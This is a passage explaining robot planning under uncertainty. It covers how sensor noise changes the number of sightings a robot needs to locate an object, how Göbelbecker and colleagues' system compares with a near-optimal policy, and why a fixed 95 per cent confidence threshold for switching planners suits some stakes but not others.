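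The quality of the sensors matters so much because it determines how many sightings the robot needs. Suppose the robot is 60 per cent sure that a box is in the kitchen. The reliable sensors sometimes missed an object but never reported one that wasn't there, so a single sighting makes the robot certain. The noisy ones detected an object that was present half the time and reported an absent one 20 per cent of the time. With these, the robot needs three sightings in a row to get above 95 per cent, and a miss lowers its confidence, so it has to plan where to look and when to stop.

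On small problems with about 5,000 states, Göbelbecker and colleagues could also compare the system with a nearly optimal policy. The system succeeded almost as often, but its plans were less efficient. They attributed much of the inefficiency to the fast planner, which always works on the assumption that the object is present and so never stops searching.

The switching planner and the hybrid would behave alike in the original ten-environment example. At the start no environment has a probability near 95 per cent, so both would weigh the alternatives, and after a failure both would act on E10. They differ when the stakes change, because a fixed threshold of 95 per cent is right only if a wrong assumption loses 19 times as much as a right one gains. That threshold is probably too cautious for a robot looking for cornflakes, and it is not cautious enough for one that might fall down the stairs.
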